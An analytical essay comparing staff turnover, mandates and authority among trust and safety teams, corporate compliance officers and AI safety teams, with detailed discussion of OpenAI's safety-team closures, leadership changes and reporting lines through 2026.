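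Companies give different reasons for changing their trust and safety teams. TikTok laid off trust and safety staff in Asia, Europe, the Middle East and Africa in February 2025, and sources described the layoffs as part of a restructuring (Ascott, 2025, *TikTok Slashes Trust And Safety Team*). TikTok's chief executive had earlier promised to spend more than $2 billion on trust and safety. The layoffs are compatible with that promise, since a company can spend more on software or contractors while employing fewer people. Meta presented its changes of January 2025 as a defence of free expression. It ended its third-party fact-checking programme, reduced automated detection of rule-breaking posts, and moved trust and safety teams from California to Texas.

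The professionals tend to be more cynical. One of Moran and colleagues' interviewees, quoted in Tech Policy Press, suspected that companies were testing "how little moderation they can do" around elections. Another thought that a chief executive's job was to maximise shareholder value and that he would do the right thing only when it served that purpose. The interviewees may be right, but they were inferring their employers' motives, and people who have just seen colleagues lose their jobs are unlikely to judge those motives generously.

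If they are right, narrower mandates and layoffs both result from leaders wanting less moderation. A more precise charter would not have saved those jobs, and might even have made them easier to cut, because executives could have seen exactly which tasks to drop.

The strongest evidence that users suffered comes from Twitter. In the weeks after Musk took over, the average proportion of hate speech on the platform quadrupled, according to research that Blackwell cites. But the increase can't be attributed to staff cuts alone, because Musk also reinstated more than 6,000 banned accounts, and some users may have expected the new owner to be more tolerant of abuse. The increase also came too quickly to be much evidence about institutional memory, which would be more likely to matter months later, when a new team faced a problem that the old team had dealt with before.

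Meta's changes raise the same difficulty, because the company altered its rules as well as its teams. A sudden, accidental loss of moderators might offer a cleaner test. One of Blackwell's participants recalled a storm in the Philippines that cut power and left no reviewers there able to work. The rules stayed the same, so a platform with regular estimates of abuse could have compared the days before and after the storm. Blackwell does not report whether anyone did.

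### Automation and the move to compliance

Automation probably explains some of the shrinkage in moderation, but it is hard to say how much. Participants in the 2022 workshops expected software to handle the easy cases and leave people with the difficult ones, and a data science manager at Twitter thought AI had reached its limit there. Language models have improved so much since that this is no longer a safe assumption. Shulruff and Menking's interviewees already described a growing role for automation by mid-2024. WWSG's *One reason so many are quitting* describes companies adopting AI tools to classify content and assess risk, often alongside human reviewers.

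Automation does not seem to fully explain the staff cuts. Twitter's first cuts came shortly before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the current generation of AI cannot have replaced the people who left. Meta reduced its automated detection in 2025, whereas a company that simply wanted machines to take over the same work would have expanded it. Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025) describes companies rolling back policies as their workforces shrank, and a platform with fewer rules needs fewer people to enforce them.

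A platform could distinguish these explanations by publishing its number of moderators and a regular estimate of how much abuse they miss, with a consistent definition of abuse. If software is replacing moderators successfully, the number of moderators should fall without an increase in missed abuse. Total removals would be a poor substitute for that estimate because they also fall when a company decides to allow more content.

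The remaining in-house jobs are also changing. Platformer describes a shift from work centred on human rights towards legal compliance, and *Is Trust & Safety Dead, or Just Evolving?* (Jackson, 2025) notes that some observers consider this compliance "performative". According to job-market data cited by WWSG, about one in five new trust and safety roles in 2025 were in policy and compliance, and employers filled many of them with compliance professionals from outside trust and safety.

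A legal duty can give these newcomers what their predecessors often lacked, such as a definite deadline or a report the company has to publish. Erin, whom Shulruff and Menking interviewed, expected the field to become more professional but less flexible. A compliance specialist may know exactly what the law requires and still miss a new kind of abuse that no law covers, while an experienced investigator might have recognised it from a similar case years earlier.

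## Turnover and authority in corporate compliance

Many large companies created ethics and compliance posts in response to laws that followed the corporate scandals of the 1980s and 1990s. Compliance officers have therefore had longer than AI safety staff to work out what their job is. Having a compliance officer does not always prevent misconduct, as the later scandals at Volkswagen and Wells Fargo showed (Diepenbrock, 2017, *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds*). Surveys have covered how much authority compliance officers have and whether they want to leave, and regulators have had to decide how much of a company's failure to blame on them.

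### A conflict built into the job

Suppose a company sells hospital scanners, and its sales director wants to pay a consultant $200,000 to help win a contract from a foreign health ministry. The compliance officer suspects that some of the money will go to a government official, which would violate the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), the American law against bribing foreign officials. If she blocks the payment, the company may lose the contract and the sales director may lose his bonus, but if she approves it, she may be helping to commit a crime.

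Compliance officers depend on their employer's profits for their living, but they are responsible for keeping it within the law even when that costs money. The New York City Bar Association's *Report on Chief Compliance Officer Liability in the Financial Sector* (2020) describes this tension as nearly inherent in the role. It arises because companies need compliance officers precisely for the cases where profit and the law conflict.

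A company can make the conflict easier to manage by involving the compliance officer early. She can suggest a safer way to compete if she hears about the consultant while the sales team is still planning its bid, but if she first hears about him on the day the payment is due, she can only approve it or refuse. The Bar Association cites a 2016 survey by the accounting firm PwC in which only 35 percent of respondents said their chief compliance officer helped to develop or implement corporate strategy.

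### What compliance officers report

Corporate Compliance Insights' *Compliance Officer Working Conditions, Stress & Mental Health* (2025) is a trade publisher's May–July 2024 survey of 344 people who said they worked in compliance. A third worked in health care, pharmaceuticals or life sciences, 18 percent in finance and insurance, and only 6 percent in technology. People chose whether to take part, so the sample may include too many who wanted to complain, or too few who were badly overworked.

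Fifty-one percent of respondents felt burned out. Twenty percent were actively looking for another job in compliance or risk, and 8 percent were looking for one outside the field. A further 51 percent were not looking but would take the right job if it came along. Many contented people would probably say the same, so this last figure is less alarming than it sounds.

The compliance officers surveyed seem to be stressed more by role overload than by unclear roles. The publisher grouped their complaints into 15 themes and listed "lack of role clarity and autonomy" twelfth. Heavy workloads and scarce resources came first, followed by unrealistic deadlines and problems with leadership. The ranking is rough, since the publisher gives no percentages for the themes. The twelfth theme also combines unclear boundaries with conflicting responsibilities and a lack of freedom, so it does not measure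 ambiguity alone.

The survey also asked whether respondents' compliance programmes met standards that the U.S. Department of Justice uses. Sixty-nine percent agreed that their programme worked in practice, but only 49 percent agreed that it was "empowered to function effectively" and 27 percent that it was adequately resourced. So at least 42 percent thought their programme worked but did not agree that it had adequate resources. Perhaps they had found ways to manage with little. Like safety teams, they may also have had trouble telling whether their programme worked. People also tend to judge their own efforts more generously than their budget, and 96 percent of respondents said they were good at what they did.

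The profession shows signs of maturing. The share of respondents with more than 15 years in compliance rose from 24 percent in the publisher's previous survey, in 2021, to 32 percent. The share who felt effective rose from 57 to 73 percent, and burnout fell from 59 percent. However, the two surveys did not follow the same people, the earlier one took place during the pandemic, and neither could include officers who had already left the field. The larger share of veterans could mean that people are staying longer, that fewer newcomers are arriving, or that more veterans answered.

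### Reporting to the general counsel or the chief executive

About a quarter of respondents reported to the legal department or the general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer. They were much less satisfied with their reporting line than people who reported to the chief executive or the board.

| Reports to | Share of respondents | Call it effective | Call it ineffective |
|---|---|---|---|
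| Legal department or general counsel | 26% | 40% | 27% |
| Chief compliance officer | 24% | 68% | 4% |
| Chief executive or president | 14% | 72% | 6% |
| Board of directors | 8% | 71% | 4% |
| Chief operating officer | 5% | 63% | 13% |
| Audit committee | 2% | 88% | 0% |

*Ratings of the most relevant reporting lines in the Corporate Compliance Insights survey. Each rating combines two answers, such as "effective" and "very effective"; the remaining respondents were neutral.*

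In the scanner example, a general counsel might ask whether the company could defend the payment in court, while the compliance officer asks whether the company should make it. If she works for him, the company is likely to decide based on his question. One respondent wrote that in a dispute "Legal wins by default." Another had only a secondary, "dotted" reporting line to the general counsel, but felt pressure to agree with him because he controlled the budget.

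These ratings are opinions about bosses, and the survey did not check whether any reporting arrangement was associated with less misconduct. People who report to a chief executive are also likely to be more senior, and might be happier under any arrangement. The favourable ratings of audit committees come from about eight people. Even among those who reported to lawyers, more called the arrangement effective than ineffective.

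The publisher's editorial director, Jennifer Gaskin, nevertheless describes organisational structure as part of the root cause of compliance officers' stress. Among respondents who considered their reporting structure effective, 31 percent had high job-related stress, compared with 60 percent of those who considered it ineffective. But each respondent rated both the structure and their own stress, as in many questionnaires on role ambiguity, so general unhappiness at work could explain part of the difference.

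### How often they actually leave

The survey measured intentions to leave, but its figures on tenure allow a rough estimate of actual turnover. Fifty-four percent of respondents had worked for their organisation for five years or less. If staff numbers were constant and everyone were equally likely to leave, annual turnover would be

1 − 0.46^(1/5) ≈ 0.14,

or about 14 percent. That is half of the 28 percent who were actively looking for another job. Growth could make this estimate too high, as with the moderators' figures. But the shortest tenure listed was six months, so the survey may have missed the newest recruits.

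Eighty-two percent of these people had more than five years' experience in compliance, but only 46 percent had been with their current employer that long. At least 36 percent must therefore have done compliance work elsewhere first, and their former employers lost whatever they knew about particular executives, customers and old investigations.

Figures on chief compliance officers come mainly from Russell Reynolds, an executive recruiting firm. The firm found "startling turnover" among them, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Wanted* (2016). Forty percent of those at asset managers had started within the previous two years, and nearly 60 percent of these recent appointees came from outside the company. Under the same assumptions as before, the 40 percent figure implies annual turnover of about 23 percent (1 − 0.6^(1/2)).

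That is probably too high, since financial firms were expanding compliance at the time and some of the appointments may have been to new posts. The numbers also seem small. Russell Reynolds's own report that spring, Dow's *How the Chief Compliance Officer Role is Transforming Across Financial Services* (2016), covered a little over 72 compliance chiefs across banking, insurance and asset management. If a third of them worked in asset management, 40 percent of that group would be about ten people. A recruiter also has a commercial interest in telling companies that good candidates are scarce and often change jobs.

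The firm later studied 100 of the largest financial companies for Dow and McKinnon's *Compliance Comes of Age in Turbulent Times* (2019). American Banker's *Changing of the guard a frequent occurrence in bank compliance* reports that, over three years, banks filled 78 percent of their openings for compliance chiefs from within, compared with 43 percent at asset managers and 41 percent at insurers. Promoting from within may matter more for institutional memory than the turnover rate does. A promoted deputy already knows which branch manager hides bad news, so the bank loses less when her predecessor leaves than it would if a stranger replaced him. These figures are several years old, however, and academic research on how often compliance chiefs leave seems scarce.

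A small firm may have no deputy to take over from its compliance chief. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Cites Adviser Whose Founder and CCO Had Died* (2025) describes an investment adviser whose founder, who was also its chief compliance officer, died in 2019. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, alleged that the firm had no plan for losing key people. The firm hired an outside compliance officer but allegedly had still not fixed many of its problems by 2021. The death may have weakened oversight, but the firm's policies were allegedly already inadequate, so even a successor who knew everything the founder had known might have inherited the same problems.

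### Personal liability

Compliance officers can be fined or lose their careers over failures at their companies. The law often places the duty on the company, which leaves officers unsure how much of it falls on them personally.

In a 2015 speech, the SEC's head of enforcement said the agency charges compliance chiefs who have taken part in misconduct, obstructed or misled the agency, or shown a "wholesale failure" to do their job. The New York City Bar Association largely accepts punishing misconduct and obstruction, but considers "wholesale failure" too vague. In a 2018 case against Thaddeus North, a brokerage's compliance chief, the SEC said instead that an officer could be liable if he "fails meaningfully to implement" compliance programmes. The Bar Association reads this as a wider standard. An officer who has put most of a programme in place but left a serious gap could reasonably wonder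 which standard applies to her.

A portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock ran a fund with large holdings connected to his family's business. BlackRock's compliance chief knew about this and oversaw a review that found no conflict of interest. The SEC disagreed, and found that the compliance chief had caused the company's violations, although the rules applied to the company. The Bar Association concedes that the conflict looks obvious in hindsight, but objects that the SEC did not explain why the compliance chief should be held personally responsible as well as the company.

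Other cases are less sympathetic. John Telfer, a brokerage's compliance chief, failed to investigate suspicious transactions even after others had pointed out warning signs. Thomas Haider ran compliance at the money-transfer company MoneyGram while fraudsters used the service to steal from customers. The US Treasury fined him $1 million for failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering, and he later settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money-transfer companies.

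The Bar Association argues that fear of liability could drive good people out of compliance. It cites surveys by the law firm DLA Piper, in which 74 percent of compliance chiefs were at least somewhat concerned about personal liability. In the 2016 survey, two-thirds said the risk would make them think more carefully about future roles. In the Corporate Compliance Insights survey, half of respondents called the threat of personal liability a stressor. But none of these figures measure how many people left because of that threat. The Bar Association wrote its report with three financial industry groups, whose members have an interest in milder enforcement. It also admits that regulators had recently brought few cases over conduct arguably in good faith.

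Personal liability can also strengthen an officer's position. If the sales director keeps pressing for the $200,000 payment, she can tell him that she could be fined for approving it, which is harder to argue with than a general appeal to ethics. But if she lacks the power to stop the payment, liability adds to her worries and does little to protect the company.

Several proposals would tie liability more closely to authority. In 2015, SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher dissented from two settlements with compliance chiefs and called for clearer rules about their responsibilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Controversy Over Compliance Officer Liability*. In June 2021, the Bar Association followed its report with a list of factors for and against charging an officer (CCH, *City Bar Creates Framework for Regulatory Evaluation of Charging Decisions*, 2021). The National Society of Compliance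 Professionals (NSCP, 2023) wanted regulators to look earlier at whether the firm had given its officer enough support, resources and authority. Under that approach, an officer who asked for two investigators and got none would be in a better position than one who never asked.

The dispute continues. Five years after the 2015 speech, another SEC commissioner, Peirce (2020), noted that people still relied on it because they had no newer formal guidance. The SEC brought several more cases against investment advisers' compliance chiefs in 2025, according to Willkie's *Recent SEC Enforcement Cases Against Chief Compliance Officers* (2025).

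### What prosecutors ask about authority

American prosecutors also examine how a company treats its compliance staff. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 guidance, they ask whether a compliance programme is well designed, works in practice, and is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively". An earlier version of the guidance shows what empowerment might involve. It includes questions about how compliance compares with the company's other strategic functions in pay, rank, resources and access to decision-makers, whether compliance staff report directly to anyone on the board, and how often they meet the board. It also includes a question about the turnover rate among compliance staff, so a company that keeps losing them may have to explain why.

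The guidance provides questions for judging each company individually and does not prescribe a structure. A company could have its compliance chief report to the general counsel and still persuade prosecutors that she was independent. Some critics object to even this level of government involvement. Griffith (2020), in *Agency, Authority, and Compliance*, argues that compliance often becomes a way for regulators to influence companies from within, and that government should make and enforce laws but stay out of how companies organise compliance.

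The guidance matters most to a company that expects prosecutors to investigate it. A Justice Department policy from March 2026 gives such companies more reason to find misconduct themselves, because those that report it may avoid charges or pay much smaller penalties, according to Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). A compliance officer could use this to argue for more investigators. But the policy also continues the department's retreat from imposing outside monitors, which leaves more of the checking to the company's own staff.

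On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced separate guidance for judging compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use "Super Intelligence", its term for advanced AI. In the announcement, an official who helps lead the department's task force on the subject urged companies to limit the authority of AI agents, monitor their effects in real time and welcome independent testing. Each company will need someone to do this work, so the older questions about rank, resources and access to the board will also be relevant to AI safety teams.

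### Whether a higher rank means more control

Liu, Xu and Liu (2021), in *To control or to compromise?*, found that companies with higher-ranking compliance chiefs were more likely to have violated the FCPA, although prosecutors' interest in rank suggests that senior chiefs should be better at preventing misconduct. These companies also paid higher audit fees, the amount a company pays outside accountants to check its books, even when there was no violation.

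Liu and colleagues interpret a promotion as a "compromise" that allows more aggressive compliance policies. Once the officer joins senior management, she may start to see the scanner contract as her success too and look for a way to approve the consultant's payment. An impressive title may also reassure the board that somebody is dealing with the problem.

But risky companies may be more likely to give the compliance chief a senior rank. A company that sells to governments in countries where officials often demand bribes has good reason to hire a senior compliance chief, and it would face more bribery than a domestic supermarket whatever the chief's rank. The higher audit fees fit this explanation at least as well. Liu and colleagues take them as a sign that auditors see a danger in the promotion itself, but auditors tend to charge more for complicated or risky companies, and they may be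 reacting to the foreign business that led to the promotion.

A company may also promote its compliance chief after a bribe has been paid. The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to judge a compliance programme both as it was at the time of the offence and as it is when they decide on charges, so a company under investigation can improve its position by giving its compliance chief a better title. If a researcher recorded the chief's new rank alongside the earlier bribe, the promotion would appear to have contributed to the bribery.

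Better detection could produce the same pattern, because records contain only the violations that someone discovered. For example, 10 of 100 companies with senior compliance chiefs might pay bribes, compared with 20 of 100 companies with junior ones. If the senior chiefs expose six cases and the junior chiefs expose four, the companies with senior chiefs will have the worse record even though half as many of them pay bribes.

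The study is therefore weak evidence that promoting a compliance chief causes bribery, and it does not support the idea that promotion prevents it. Rank is also an imperfect measure of authority. The New York City Bar Association notes that at some large institutions a chief compliance officer covers only one part of the business and may have no power to make decisions across the others. Similarly, Del Harvey was a vice president at Twitter but could not stop the change to blocking.

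A better test would follow the same companies before and after they changed the post's rank, and date each bribe by when the company paid it. It would also record whether the promotion came with the right to stop a payment. A vice president who can only advise the sales director may prevent fewer bribes than a middle manager who must sign before the bank releases the money.

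## Departures and reorganisations in AI safety teams

Most public information about turnover in AI safety teams comes from resignation letters, leaked memos and news reports rather than surveys, and most of it concerns OpenAI. Since 2024 the company has closed three teams with safety-related mandates, and in August 2026 it disputed a report that it had closed a fourth.

### Four teams at OpenAI

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and a co-founder, led the team with alignment researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised them 20 percent of its computing power, which Lawfare considers a serious commitment for a company whose main expense is computing. Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its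 remaining members to other research groups, according to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Business Insider.

Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, describes OpenAI's AGI Readiness team as thinking about policies to help both the company and society at large. OpenAI uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and other departments absorbed his team, according to the newsletter Obsolete.

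The purpose of the Mission Alignment team is less clear. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says OpenAI created it in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes OpenAI's description of a team that would keep its AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values." Promoting a mission sounds like work with colleagues and the public, while keeping systems trustworthy sounds like technical research. Gizmodo took the team to be a successor to Superalignment. The team's seven members may still have understood their role, and OpenAI may simply have explained it badly.

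OpenAI's Preparedness team, formed in late 2023, was the team closest to release decisions. It tracked whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon.

| Team | Stated mandate | Leaders | Lifespan | Where people and work went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Find ways to control AI much smarter than people | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | July 2023 to May 2024 | Both leaders left; the others joined other research teams |
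| AGI Readiness | Develop policies to help OpenAI and society prepare for AGI | Miles Brundage | Until October 2024 | Brundage left; other departments absorbed the team |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission, or keep its AI safe and trustworthy | Joshua Achiam | September 2024 to early 2026 | Staff joined other teams; Achiam became "chief futurist", then left in July 2026 |
| Preparedness | Track and limit catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still in existence (disputed) | Senior staff in existing teams each lead work on one kind of risk |

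*OpenAI's safety teams.*

OpenAI's Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams closed after their leaders resigned. The resignations seem to have helped end the teams' mandates, perhaps because OpenAI had built each team around one or two people and saw no reason to keep it without them. If unclear mandates drive people out, one would expect the confusion to come before the resignations. But the order of public announcements can mislead, since a leader may resign because he knows his team is about to close.

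### The heads of Preparedness

| Period | Head of Preparedness |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 to July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry, until OpenAI moved him to research on AI reasoning |
| July 2024 to about March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, until he joined a healthcare team at OpenAI |
| About March 2025 to February 2026 | No announced head |
| From February 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic |

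OpenAI made no public announcement when it reassigned Mądry, an MIT professor. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had been the only person in a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all." This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, the team lost much of its authority through a reassignment that would not appear in any count of departures.

Candela's exit looks more like a career change. He had been a manager since 2009 and missed hands-on work. Three weeks after leaving the job, he announced on LinkedIn that he was now an intern.

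The post then stayed empty for about ten months. OpenAI continued the work, and a spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams now shared it. A committee of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, had taken over all governance under Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years. The committee's leaders were to serve one-year terms, which OpenAI said would balance continuity with fresh perspectives. These terms resemble the planned rotation of bank examiners, and the arrangement could have preserved a good deal of knowledge while the top job was vacant.

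In December 2025 OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that the job would be stressful (Rogelberg, 2025, *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary*). Altman announced Dylan Scandinaro's appointment on 3 February 2026 (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*). He called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate" (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). Scandinaro had worked on AI safety at Anthropic, so he presumably knew the risks well, but with no sitting predecessor, he would have had to find other people who remembered why OpenAI had chosen its existing tests and limits.

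### The merger and the dispute of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024, the year she left. Saachi Jain became interim head under Glaese. According to Stan, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

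A few weeks later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) repeated the report on 17 August and added an OpenAI spokesperson's reply the next day: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI), all of whom reported to Jain, whom the spokesperson called "our head of safety". The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

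The two accounts are closer than the headlines suggest. Both have senior people in charge of separate risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. They disagree about whether people in different teams who report to the same executive still count as a team, and calling the team "disbanded" doesn't resolve that. It would be more useful to know whether Jain sees every test result before a model is released, has her own staff to compare the results, and can delay the release if she doesn't like what she finds, but OpenAI's statement covers only the reporting line.

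The arrangement may also not have been entirely new. In April 2025, OpenAI had already described Preparedness work as spread across several teams. The company may have dispersed the work that spring, brought some of it back together when it hired Scandinaro, and dispersed it again in July 2026. Or the work may have stayed dispersed, and the Financial Times reported a gradual change as if it had happened on one date. In either case, an employee who worked there from 2024 through the summer of 2026 would have had to relearn more than once who was responsible for what.

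### Specialists in every team, or one central team

OpenAI's leaders defend the changes. Chen wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*). Greg Brockman, the company's president, said the changes to Preparedness would bring research, safety, security and model development closer together (CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*). A spokesperson added that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and that good research decisions require understanding the dangers (金融界).

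This is a good argument, and it addresses a problem many responsible AI staff complain about, which is that product teams consult them too late. A biologist working beside the people training a new model might notice in the third week that it has started giving useful answers about growing a dangerous virus, and ask them to change the training data. A central team that receives the finished model in the tenth week can recommend a filter or a delay.

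Faster development strengthens the argument, because a central team that has to review everything can build up a backlog. Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before" (Gizmodo).

Critics worry that specialists will miss risks that span more than one field. In Constantin's words, "no single team now holds the whole picture." For example, the cybersecurity lead might find that a model can break into a poorly protected laboratory network, while the biology lead finds that it can interpret stolen research on viruses but can't find such research by itself. Each might judge the model acceptable, but someone who saw both results would probably worry that it could steal the research and then explain it.

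A safety specialist inside a product or research group works with people who want to finish the model, and her promotion may depend on one of them. The same conflict now exists at the top of OpenAI's safety organisation, because Glaese is responsible for both research and safety. She can settle disputes between the two quickly, which is useful when a launch is close. But if she always sides with research, people outside her organisation may never learn about the disputes.

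Dispersal also changes how easily a company can cut its safety staff. A company can close a central team with one decision, and the closure usually makes the news. Specialists spread across ten groups are harder to remove all at once, but a company could let their number fall from ten to four over two years without anyone outside noticing.

A company could combine the two designs by placing specialists inside the research groups and giving a small central office all their results and the right to hold a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may do something like this, since the company said in 2025 that the group decided which safeguards were necessary. No public study compares AI companies that have central teams with those that don't, so companies have to choose based on arguments and experience from other fields.

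### Closures and exits elsewhere

Companies were breaking up ethics teams before most of these AI safety teams existed. Google lost the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, in bitter disputes in 2020 and 2021. Twitter eliminated its machine-learning ethics team in the layoffs of November 2022. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. Later that year, Meta split up its Responsible AI team and sent most of the members to work on generative AI. In 2026 Google moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind, its AI laboratory. The move affected more than ten times as many people as the Mission Alignment closure, but a transfer does not necessarily involve resignations.

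Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded partly over concerns about safety, has also had public resignations. Mrinank Sharma, who led its Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril" (Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026)). The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that September. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports his warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

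### The reasons people gave

Most people who publicly explained why they left described a conflict with the company's aims. Leike said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). Another OpenAI researcher resigned in February 2026 with "deep reservations" about the company's advertising plans (CNN, 2026). But Sharma's letter was as much about the state of the world as about Anthropic, though he also wrote about values and the pressures on them (Intelligibberish, *The Safety Teams Keep Disappearing*, 2026).

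David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in October 2026, seems to have had a clear job. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, so a more precise job description would not have answered his complaint. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI releases systems and then fixes what goes wrong, and that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). He again called the culture broken in a radio interview with Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

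Lack of resources comes up less often, but the evidence for it is more concrete. Leike said that his team, Superalignment, had been "struggling for compute". According to Tech Brew, a later New Yorker investigation found that the team received only about 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware. That is at most a tenth of the 20 percent in the headlines, but the pledge could be read in more than one way. OpenAI's 2023 announcement promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured *by then*, spread over four years. If the company's total had since grown fivefold, the pledge would equal only 4 percent of the new total, even before dividing it by year. The team's lack of resources may therefore have been partly a problem of an unclear mandate, since nobody outside the company could say how much computing power the team was entitled to in a given month.

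Some people left OpenAI for work they preferred. Brundage hoped to publish more freely and work more independently, although he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence. John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, a start-up that Weng also joined. OpenAI lost institutional memory through these moves, but the field did not necessarily lose it, and OpenAI gained some of Anthropic's experience by hiring Scandinaro.

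None of the well-known people who left gave an unclear mandate as their main reason. The closest account comes from an anonymous former OpenAI employee, who told Obsolete that details of safety procedures were "very siloed". This person could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise or who was working on it. This describes role ambiguity very well, but Obsolete does not report that the ambiguity caused the departure.

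Public explanations for leaving are a biased sample. A researcher who thinks her employer is endangering humanity has more reason to write an essay about it than one who is tired of not knowing who approves her tests, who will probably leave quietly. Leavers have also had legal reasons to keep quiet. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, reported on exit agreements that restricted what former OpenAI staff could say about the company, with their shares at stake. OpenAI later released people from those terms, but some had already left without giving a reason.

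Companies and former employees can also disagree about why someone left. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, over an allegation that she had discriminated against a male employee. She called the accusation "absolutely false", and OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised (CNN). Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a source who described a wave of executive exits in the summer of 2026 as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. Those exits were mostly on the business side, but Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who had been there less than a year, left at about the same time. It is unclear whether the source was also referring to these four.

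### Why headlines give no turnover rate

金融界 lists eight leaders who have left OpenAI's safety-focused teams in recent years, but the turnover rate can't be calculated from this list because OpenAI does not publish how many such leaders it had. If all eight left within two years, an average of 12 leaders would mean turnover of about 33 percent a year, which would be alarming, while an average of 40 would mean 10 percent, which is lower than the rough estimate of 14 percent for compliance officers.

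News reports of departures become more misleading as safety teams grow. A company with 500 safety staff and 14 percent turnover would lose 70 of them a year, or more than one a week. Journalists could accurately report a departure every week even while the total number of safety staff grew, because people who stay seldom make the news and most new hires don't either.

Tenure can mislead for the same reason, as with FanBase's moderators. After three and a half years at OpenAI, Robinson described himself as "among the longest-tenured employees at the company" (Bot Mutiny). But if a company doubles in size every year, only about 9 percent of its employees will have been there for three and a half years, even if nobody leaves (1 ÷ 2^3.5).

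Transfers are even harder to count. When OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, all seven members left the team but stayed at the company. Some may have continued similar work under another manager, and others may have started on products. A useful turnover figure would have to distinguish between these cases.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 were left by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). If OpenAI hired no replacements, the group lost about 14 people from an average size of about 23, a turnover of roughly 61 percent in eight months.

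Kokotajlo's estimate is credible, although he was a critic of the company and decided for himself who counted as an AGI safety researcher. Goldman names at least ten of the 14 people who had left, so the main uncertainty is the size of the original group. At the compliance officers' rate, a group of 30 would have lost about three people in eight months. Even if Kokotajlo had missed half the group and it had 60 members, 14 departures would be 23 percent of it, more than twice the expected share.

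With 16 of 30 people remaining, any two colleagues had about a 28 percent chance of both still being there if departures were random. Many facts known to several people would still have survived. Kokotajlo said that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

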